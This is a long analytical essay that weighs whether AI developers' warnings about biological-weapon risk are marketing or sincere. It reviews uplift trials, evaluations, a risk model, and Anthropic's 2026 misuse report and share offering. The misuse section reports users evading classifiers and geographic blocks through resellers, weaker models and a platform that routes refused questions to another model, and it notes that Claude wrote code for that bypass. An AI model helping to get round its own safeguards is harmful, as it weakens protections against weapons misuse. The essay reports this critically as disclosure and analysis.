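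OpenAI's decision to publish counts against the marketing charge. A company that wanted to impress people with GPT-4's dangers would probably not have announced that the model raised students' scores by only a quarter of a point. But OpenAI was also selling GPT-4, and a weak result reassured officials that it could keep doing so. Any company could benefit from playing down the danger of its current product while warning about the next one.

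Still, OpenAI's statements changed with its results. In early 2024, it reported at most a mild benefit. In 2025, after its models had improved a great deal at biology, it said it could no longer rule out that they would seriously help novices. If OpenAI would have issued the same warning whatever its tests showed, it would not have published the 2024 result.

### Anthropic's trial of written plans

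Anthropic's main experiment of 2025 also used written plans. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had about ten people. The control group had the internet, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from an outside firm gave the control group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63% (each ±13 points), a ratio of 2.53.

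Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk and that anything below 2.8-fold would mean very little additional risk. Its result was just inside the range it considered safe. But with so few participants, the true figure could easily have been higher, so Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noted that if the control group scores 25%, the upper threshold of a fivefold improvement would be 125%. That would make sense only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale or explained where the thresholds came from.

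In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes judging AI safety tests by two questions: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Anthropic measured the quality of written plans. It could fairly claim that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, and that the company could no longer be sure the model was harmless. Anthropic claimed roughly this in May 2025.

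Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay. He did not say which measurements he based "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" on, but a ratio of 2.53 from a mid-2025 trial fits. If he meant that trial, he treated a score for a plan as the chance of carrying it out. A student whose mark for an essay on landing an aeroplane rises from 25% to 63% is not two and a half times as likely to land one. Anthropic was more careful in the system card for Opus 4.6, published soon after Amodei's essay. The company wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", as Transformer reported.

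### A review of eight developers

Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A few weeks after the release of Opus 4, they wrote a review of how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published something about their tests, but Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models.

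Quizzes that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought the most informative was SecureBio's test of practical virology, on which expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% in their own specialities. Models had come close to the maximum score on most of the easier tests. Although a low score on such a quiz is reassuring, a high score is hard to interpret, because a model can answer every question about a procedure and still be little help to someone who has never done it.

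The tests also left out the problems that sceptics consider most important. One is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through hands-on practice and find hard to put into words. Another is access to a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without attracting attention. Ho and Berg replied that virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory.

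One assessment concluded that tests of AI models were not strong evidence that the models could help amateurs develop bioweapons. It still found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Both conclusions are reasonable, since a company needs less evidence to take a precaution than to claim that its models have this ability.

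Ho and Berg also described an incentive that critics of the warnings rarely mention. A company that finds a dangerous ability has to delay its product or add safeguards that annoy customers, so it has a reason to test too little or underreport what it finds. The marketing charge depends on the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the danger. A company may well have both incentives, so Ho and Berg would trust outsiders' tests more.

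### The laboratory trial

The best evidence so far comes from a trial run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

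The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The last was measuring RNA. Participants received no instruction beyond a short statement of each goal, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

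Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The other results were somewhat better for the models. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. They then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they planned this analysis only after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the main result.

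Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers and the survey respondents both expected AI to more than double the success rate. This suggests that well-informed people, many with no model to sell, overestimated what the models of mid-2025 could do for beginners. Company executives could have made the same mistake in good faith.

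Over the eight weeks, participants who had the models came to think they were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association that the leading AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The industry therefore helped pay for the best evidence against its own more dramatic warnings, and did not stop the researchers from publishing it. That is hard to reconcile with a coordinated campaign to make the models look dangerous.

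### Why nine successes cannot settle the matter

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, which is too few to conclude that AI gives novices no help.

The success rate with AI was 5.2% and the rate without it was 6.6%, so the ratio was 0.79. Statisticians usually work out the margin of error for such a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error depends mainly on the number of successes in each group:

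√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.28 for a 95% range. Converted back from logarithms, that is e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, so the true ratio could plausibly be up to 3.6 times smaller or larger than the trial's. The range runs from 0.79 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 0.22 to 0.79 × 3.6 ≈ 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a more exact method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

Both ranges include 1 (no effect), 2 (a doubling), and even the possibility that AI cut the success rate by three quarters. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would have had 40 successes with AI and 50 without. The range would then have been about 0.53 to 1.18, and a doubling would have been very unlikely.

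The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial's result counts slightly against Amodei's "doubling or tripling", because a tripling is outside the range and a doubling is near its edge, but it cannot exclude a doubling.

The trial is more informative about absolute numbers. A similar rough calculation suggests that AI did not raise the completion rate by more than about six percentage points. Even if the models doubled a beginner's chances, most beginners probably still failed.

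### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a reason for the failures in the trial other than a lack of tacit knowledge. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on such knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. If so, better models would not change much. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

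The later analysis concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to work out which of 17 DNA fragments to join, and how. This step needs no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who asked for materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to make the correct products, so the rest seemed to have failed at the lab work. But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong fragments and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

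This figure is the most favourable reading, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything else. Even so, poor advice seems to have caused many of the failures that readers had blamed on inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The team expects future trials to find a larger effect.

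*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience. SecureBio has some stake in that view, since AI developers use its tests. But the finding about DNA fragments is based on participants' notebooks, and other researchers could check it.

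Another trial shows how much the answer depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, reports on novices solving biology problems at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly attempted one longer coding task each. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

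That is a large effect and hard to explain by chance. But several of the tasks came from tests on which the models already scored well alone, so a participant could do well by copying the model's answer, which is not possible in laboratory work with living cells. A company that cited only the computer trial would therefore exaggerate how much AI improves a novice's chances in a laboratory. The computer trial still matters, because it shows how well the models now do the on-screen parts of the work, and a critic who cited only the laboratory trial would leave that out.

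The laboratory trial also tested models that are more than a year old. It is good evidence about the warnings of 2025 and early 2026, most of which concerned those models or slightly later ones, but much weaker evidence about Mythos 5.1.

### From test scores to deaths

None of these experiments measures the chance that someone will carry out an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far existing tests are from estimating that chance. Turner is an academic who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. The most explicit attempt to get from test results to such an estimate is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti wrote it at GovAI, formerly the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose policy paper the LessWrong critic had audited. He was also one of the two senior authors on the Active Site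 trial.

He considers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. His model has six parts:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- how many the authorities would catch or stop
- how many would try in a given year
- how likely the virus would be to spread
- how many people it would kill

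He then supposes that AI changes some of these numbers. In his main scenario, a trial finds that 11% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can make a virus as complex as influenza with AI's help, up from about 1% without it. The AI also helps attackers produce plans that experts judge satisfactory.

Under those assumptions, and without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional harm at about $100 billion, which matches OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and estimated that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

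His method shows how a warning can be reasonable even if the event it describes is unlikely. One could accurately describe the main result as a nearly sevenfold increase in the risk of a man-made epidemic, or as a 99% chance that no such epidemic happens in a given year. A company that wanted attention would choose the first description.

The estimates are extremely uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the low end equals his best guess for a world without AI. The result also depends on how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure. He assumes that about three in every hundred million science graduates would make an attempt each year, and that AI would double this. If all his figures for intent are ten times too high, his estimate of the final risk is also ten times too high.

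Righetti was describing a possible future model. The laboratory trial gives little reason to think models had reached his threshold by mid-2025, since they probably raised the completion rate by less than ten percentage points. The comparison is rough, because most participants were still students, they had only eight weeks, and the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. But it is more useful than arguing about whether AI is "dangerous". Any developer that says its model has become a serious biological risk could say which of Righetti's numbers it thinks the model has changed, and by how much.

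### Sincere but premature

Some critics accept that the companies are worried but think they called for action before they had good evidence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made a version of this argument in 2024. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* describes Altman's and Amodei's statements to Congress the year before and some experts' calls to ban open-source models. It then cites the RAND and OpenAI studies and concludes that experts have changed their minds. It argues that a ban on open models would have been "a severe overreaction" and that governments should strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

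ITIF was right that the case for a ban was weak, because the experiments available in 2023 could not support one. But its essay treats studies of GPT-4 and its contemporaries as if they refuted a forecast about later models. Amodei had predicted that the danger would come in two or three years, so a study in January 2024 could not show that he was wrong. It also treats the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that the models add no risk, although small studies can easily miss a real effect.

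The paper's proposal has held up better than its account of the science. The DNA screening that Altman and Amodei supported in the June 2026 open letter fits the proposal because it applies whether or not the customer has used AI.

The same month, after the release of Fable 5, the blog Cremieux published a harsher critique, a guest post by an anonymous biologist titled *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complains that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but publishes little that would let others judge its competence. The Fable 5 system card reports scores for tests such as "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion", but the biologist could not find out what information the model received, what it produced or how Anthropic graded it. The post argues that anyone who uses such tests to justify restrictions and new laws should expect others to ask to see them.

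Since the biosecurity tests were secret, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a set of problems in analysing biological data that Anthropic had released two months earlier and that anyone can apply to see. In one problem, the model has to identify which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are from mice. In another, it has to find the sample that contains a certain bacterium, but the DNA in the supposedly correct sample matches a fungus. In a third, it has to put 15 samples in order of development, and the official answer simply lists them from 1 to 15. The biologist reports finding several such errors within an hour.

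These mistakes are embarrassing, but they are limited evidence about the warnings. BioMysteryBench tests data analysis, and a different team with more at stake may have checked the biosecurity tests more carefully. The author admits to not verifying every problem and to relying on an OpenAI coding tool for some of the answers. The author's expertise is also hard to assess, because they are anonymous and are described as a biologist but write as "a nonprofessional in the field". Mechanize, which sponsored the post, builds tests and training tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too.

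The biologist also argues that all technology can do harm, and that anyone who wants to regulate a product must show that its dangers are unusually large compared with its benefits. On this view, governments can wait for evidence and respond to it because models improve gradually. This is a reasonable rule for most products, but it is less convincing for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once the evidence arrives, and for a pandemic, because the first clear evidence could be an outbreak.

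The complaint about secrecy is stronger, and it applies most to Anthropic's latest claims. The company's language became firmer during 2026, but outsiders did not get correspondingly more evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out a danger, and anyone could see that its tests left room for doubt. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for known weapons. That may well be true, since the models have improved a great deal and the advice that misled novices in 2025 has become more accurate, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word. Another laboratory trial, with 2026 models and several hundred participants, would be a much better test. Anthropic has said it funds longer-term studies of laboratory skills, and it could help pay for such a trial.

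## A test case: Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers seven kinds of misuse, from hacking to fraud, between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that Anthropic said could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

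### The five cases

All five involved working scientists who got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. The company did not name the countries, the institutions or the people.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could make it more harmful. They seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models. The platform's developer had also built a way to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

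Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on Anthropic's better models block such work, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

The other three cases went largely unhindered. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox, with the stated aim of weakening a virus. One scientist compiled a catalogue of animal venoms and built a system for designing related molecules, hoping to find painkillers and antidepressants, though some of the same toxins can paralyse. Another redesigned toxins for a national research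 programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic said it had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and that they cannot reliably detect what a specialist intends to do with a new compound.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. It also told other AI developers and government authorities about the chikungunya platform. The platform's operator returned within days and later used Claude to write much of the code for sending refused questions elsewhere. Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it is unavailable, so it did not have to decide whether their work was dangerous.

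### What Anthropic could not know

Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, discussed the chikungunya project with Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised", but found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

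The company thought the cases showed that state actors it distrusts are doing research with both peaceful and hostile uses, and routinely evading its controls. It did not think Claude was shown to be contributing to an imminent biological threat. It had also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them "ordinary civilian science".

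Anthropic's argument that a sophisticated weapons programme would hide its purpose, perhaps even from its own staff, is hard to test. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. That history is a good reason not to trust appearances, but it also means that a scientist's innocent explanation can never clear them. If harmless research and a well-hidden weapons programme would produce the same conversations, Anthropic can't tell from the conversations alone which one it has found.

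The cases also have little to do with the best-known warnings about AI and biology, which concern amateurs. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey published that month in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. Those experts thought the main threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases all involved trained scientists, most of them backed by laboratories. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, the models the company had made its strongest claims about.

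### The reception

Two former officials who reviewed the report before its release were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw defence against biological weapons at the Pentagon under Obama, told Volz that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wanted only trusted researchers to have access to such models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both went further than Anthropic, which said it did not know whether the scientists were bad actors or weapons developers.

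Others worried more about the lack of rules. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out that no American law had required Anthropic to build the classifier or to publish what it found. She added that the company had not said which competitor's model received the questions that Claude refused, or whether that model answered them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts, but called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, as saying that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

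Some news outlets dropped the uncertainty about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had "used the company's artificial intelligence models to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* said much the same. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* and the headline on Volz's story both kept the word "possible", but "blocked" was generous to Anthropic, whose classifiers had let through most of the work in three cases.

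The press had exaggerated in a similar way in April. The headline of Small (2026), *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’*, attributes the quoted phrase to Anthropic, but the article quotes it from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher. Critics who count frightening headlines as evidence of a company's marketing should first check whether the company made the statement.

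In Germany, *KI als Bedrohung?* (2026) said in its headline that scientists were criticising the report. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens Anthropic discussed already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He said a military institute's involvement does not imply a weapons programme either, since the American military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether a project was part of a weapons programme, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and any other evidence that the country has such a programme.

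Koblentz and Anthropic also disagreed about how much the scientists' evasions reveal. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said scientists could equally be secretive because they want the best tools for their research and careers. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around the block to get the help their American and European colleagues already had.

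The sceptics' best point is that disguising one's location shows little more than a wish to use Claude, because a scientist in a blocked country can't use it openly. In the same report, Anthropic described a dating-app company that also used resellers and proxies. The instruction to keep toxins vague in progress reports is more suspicious, because nobody needs vague reports to get past a geographical block. But a researcher might also write vaguely to protect an unpublished discovery, or because a government treats the work as confidential.

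### The older dispute over gain-of-function research

Scientists were arguing about experiments like these long before chatbots could help with them. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out important details, then changed its mind, and the papers appeared in 2012. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review system.

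People then mainly debated whether the work was worth the risk, not whether Fouchier or Kawaoka wanted a weapon. Supporters said it would help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Opponents feared that a laboratory accident or someone copying the methods could start the pandemic the research was supposed to prevent. Anthropic gives both arguments in its account of the bird-flu case. Much of what makes that case frightening would therefore remain if the researcher had never used Claude, especially since Claude's help was mainly clerical.

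People's views on the older dispute also affect how they read the new evidence. When the chikungunya researchers later wrote up their work, they emphasised functions that the altered virus had lost, not ones it had gained. Readers who distrust them will see this as a way to avoid a controversial label, while others may think the description was accurate and the project less dangerous than Anthropic feared. Fouchier and Kawaoka's critics could take their objections to the scientists themselves, but Anthropic withheld the chikungunya researchers' names because exposure could harm people who may have done nothing wrong. That is fair to the researchers but leaves them unable to answer.

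### Marketing or disclosure?

On the marketing reading, the report was good publicity ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Investors could read that scientists at state institutions went to great trouble to use Claude, and that Claude could write a specialist grant application in about an hour. Engadget said in passing that newer models such as Fable 5 were "increasingly good at helping with scientific research". The report also made a competitor's model look less careful than Claude, and it proposed a remedy that Anthropic already offers, special access for vetted users.

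This reading explains the vivid examples and the decision to discuss painkiller research under the heading of biological misuse. It does not explain why Anthropic told investors that banned users had returned within days, that its classifiers had let toxin research through, or that Claude had helped write code to bypass its own refusals. It also does not explain why the company described the help in the bird-flu case as clerical and denied that a threat was imminent. The report also risked provoking the government. In June, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* had described the same danger in Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

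The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic had published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, well before the share sale. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO noted that the new report came out two days after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over the industry's conduct, but the company is very unlikely to have written 154 pages in two days to distract from it. A critic could more reasonably ask why Anthropic waited until September to describe cases that it had found by May, with the possible exception of the smallpox-family application. Part of the reason may be that it collects such cases into periodic reports.

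The disclosure reading is that Anthropic found people misusing its product and told the public what it found, including details that made the company look bad. This explains the admissions, the caution about intent and the decision to inform other developers. It explains less well what Anthropic chose to include and leave out. Anthropic chose five cases as examples and wrote that only some of the 35 research efforts from its 30-day search had notable potential for harm, without saying how many. Two such efforts would give a very different impression from 20. The need to protect dangerous information explains why Anthropic withheld technical details, but not why it left out that number.

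Publishing the number would be an easy first step, but a comparison group would show more. Anthropic could mix a sample of biology conversations from American and European laboratories with conversations from the blocked countries, remove anything that reveals the country, and ask outside specialists to mark the worrying ones. If the specialists marked about as many from each group, the cases would mostly show that Anthropic becomes suspicious when ordinary dual-use science happens in certain places. If they marked far more from the blocked countries, Koblentz's innocent explanation would become less likely.

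An outside reviewer could also read the full conversations and publish a judgment without revealing the biology. Anthropic has allowed something like this before. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. It also saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review concerned AI systems doing AI research, but the arrangement would suit biology even better because so much of the evidence has to stay secret.

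Such a review would show whether Anthropic described the cases fairly, but not why it published them. Proof that one of the scientists was working on a weapon would not reveal the motive either, since a company can advertise with a true story. The most direct evidence of motive would be the company's internal discussions about when to publish and which cases to include, but its later reports will be easier to obtain. A company committed to disclosure would keep publishing the number of suspicious biology cases even in periods when it found few, and would keep admitting what its safeguards missed even though it now has shareholders to reassure.

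## Do the warnings pay the companies that give them?

Outsiders can test the marketing charge without reading a company's internal discussions. If companies warn about bioweapons to sell AI, the warnings should cluster around product launches and fundraising, and they should bring in customers or capital. They should also cost little, since no company would keep paying for an advertisement that loses money.

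### Timing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for selling shares to the public. It published the full version on 26 October and listed on the stock exchange on 19 November. The table lists the main warnings alongside these dates and the companies' launches. In one of these warnings, in February 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models had knowingly supported work on chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

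| Date | Warning | Nearest launch or step towards the share offering |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei's Senate testimony | Claude 2, two weeks earlier |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Opus 4 | Launch of Opus 4 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI expects upcoming models to reach High | ChatGPT agent, a month later |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | Opus 4.6, shortly afterwards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's report mentioning chemical weapons | Opus 4.6, days earlier |
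| 4 June 2026 | Open letter on synthetic DNA | Draft paperwork, three days earlier |
| 9 June 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Launch of both models |
| 1 September 2026 | System card for Mythos 5.1 | Launch of Mythos 5.1 |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic's report on misuse | Full paperwork, about six weeks later |

Every warning in the table came fairly close to the time the company was launching or selling something. But AI companies launch models so often that few dates are far from a launch. If a company releases a model every two months, and a critic counts any warning within two weeks before or after a release, about 46% of the days in a year fall in that window. Counting share offerings as well raises the figure.

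Anthropic and OpenAI also promise in their safety policies to assess a model before they release it, so their system cards would coincide with launches even if neither company cared about publicity. The warnings they could have published at any time are better evidence of whether they time warnings for their own benefit. The open letter and the misuse report came after Anthropic submitted its draft, but Amodei's essay came at least four months before the submission, and a Senate committee chose the date of his testimony.

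The critics' best evidence on timing is that Anthropic's wording became firmest between June and September 2026, just before it sold shares. But its models also improved over those months, which would explain the firmer wording equally well. And in April, when Anthropic was presumably already preparing the offering, it rated the biological risk from Mythos Preview as low.

### Revenue and the share offering

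Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, used ChatGPT to extract these figures from the company's filing. The share offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, at just over $97. American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

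The company that has warned most about biological weapons also became rich very quickly. That doesn't show that the warnings made it rich, because as models improve, they sell better and also come closer to the safety thresholds that trigger warnings. Similarly, a motorcycle maker that releases a faster bike will print a sterner safety notice and may sell more bikes, but few customers will buy one because of the notice.

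The growth figures do not follow the warnings closely either. Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024, the year before it applied its stronger safeguards to any model. In June 2026 it published its firmest statement so far about what a model could do for an attacker. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, when revenue reached roughly $17 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI, Fable's rules on retaining data and perhaps the season. The warnings may still have increased sales, since growth might have slowed even more without them.

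SpaceX is a crude comparison. It also develops AI, and it raised nearly as much money while saying much less about danger in its filing. But it sells rockets and satellite internet too, so investors had other reasons to buy.

A critic may also suspect Anthropic's founders of warning for personal gain. The seven say they plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That would leave them about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. If they keep the pledge, simple greed is a less likely motive, but they still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because they could then give away more.

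### What Anthropic told investors

An American company must file a Form S-1, which lists the risks to investors, before first selling shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

Anthropic repeated its biological warning in its S-1 filing, writing that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expected the same of future models. It admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026)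 quotes another passage, in which Anthropic described cyberattacks by criminals using AI and added that misuse in areas such as biology "could result in even greater harm".

The website The State of AI argues that talk of existential danger used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors, but that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. The warnings in the filing therefore carry more weight than those in an essay or interview. However, investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk but have little reason to sue it for listing too many, so lawyers tend to include everything. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic considered the biological danger serious enough to disclose, but weak evidence of how large it thought the danger was.

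If danger attracts investors, Anthropic would be expected to emphasise it in its IPO filing, and readers disagree about whether it did. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company's statements for years, thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" and wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Both could be right, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own earlier statements. Mowshowitz was writing mainly about human extinction, but his reading counts against the marketing charge, because a company that used fear to attract investors would have little reason to tone it down for them.

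One sentence in the founders' letter to investors fits the charge better. In it, they described AI as a way to "harness cognition itself" and added that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Mentioning the danger does help to convey how powerful the product is. Ortutay similarly writes that enormous risk, combined with enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, but she gives no figures for how many customers or investors it persuades.

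Other parts of the filing show how the dangers of AI could drive investors away. Anthropic wrote that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover. In September, Semafor had called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" in *How do you price the end of the world?* and wondered how the lawyers would handle it.

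Anthropic also told investors that its statements on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thought this could mean investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and enforcement that its rivals might escape. Anthropic still expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out. This is some evidence that the company sees its advocacy as a risk to the business, but a list of risks would not include any hope that a new law might hurt competitors.

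### How to test for cause

Economists often use an event study to find out whether news changed a company's value. They estimate how the share price would have moved on an ordinary day, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract that from how it actually moved. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

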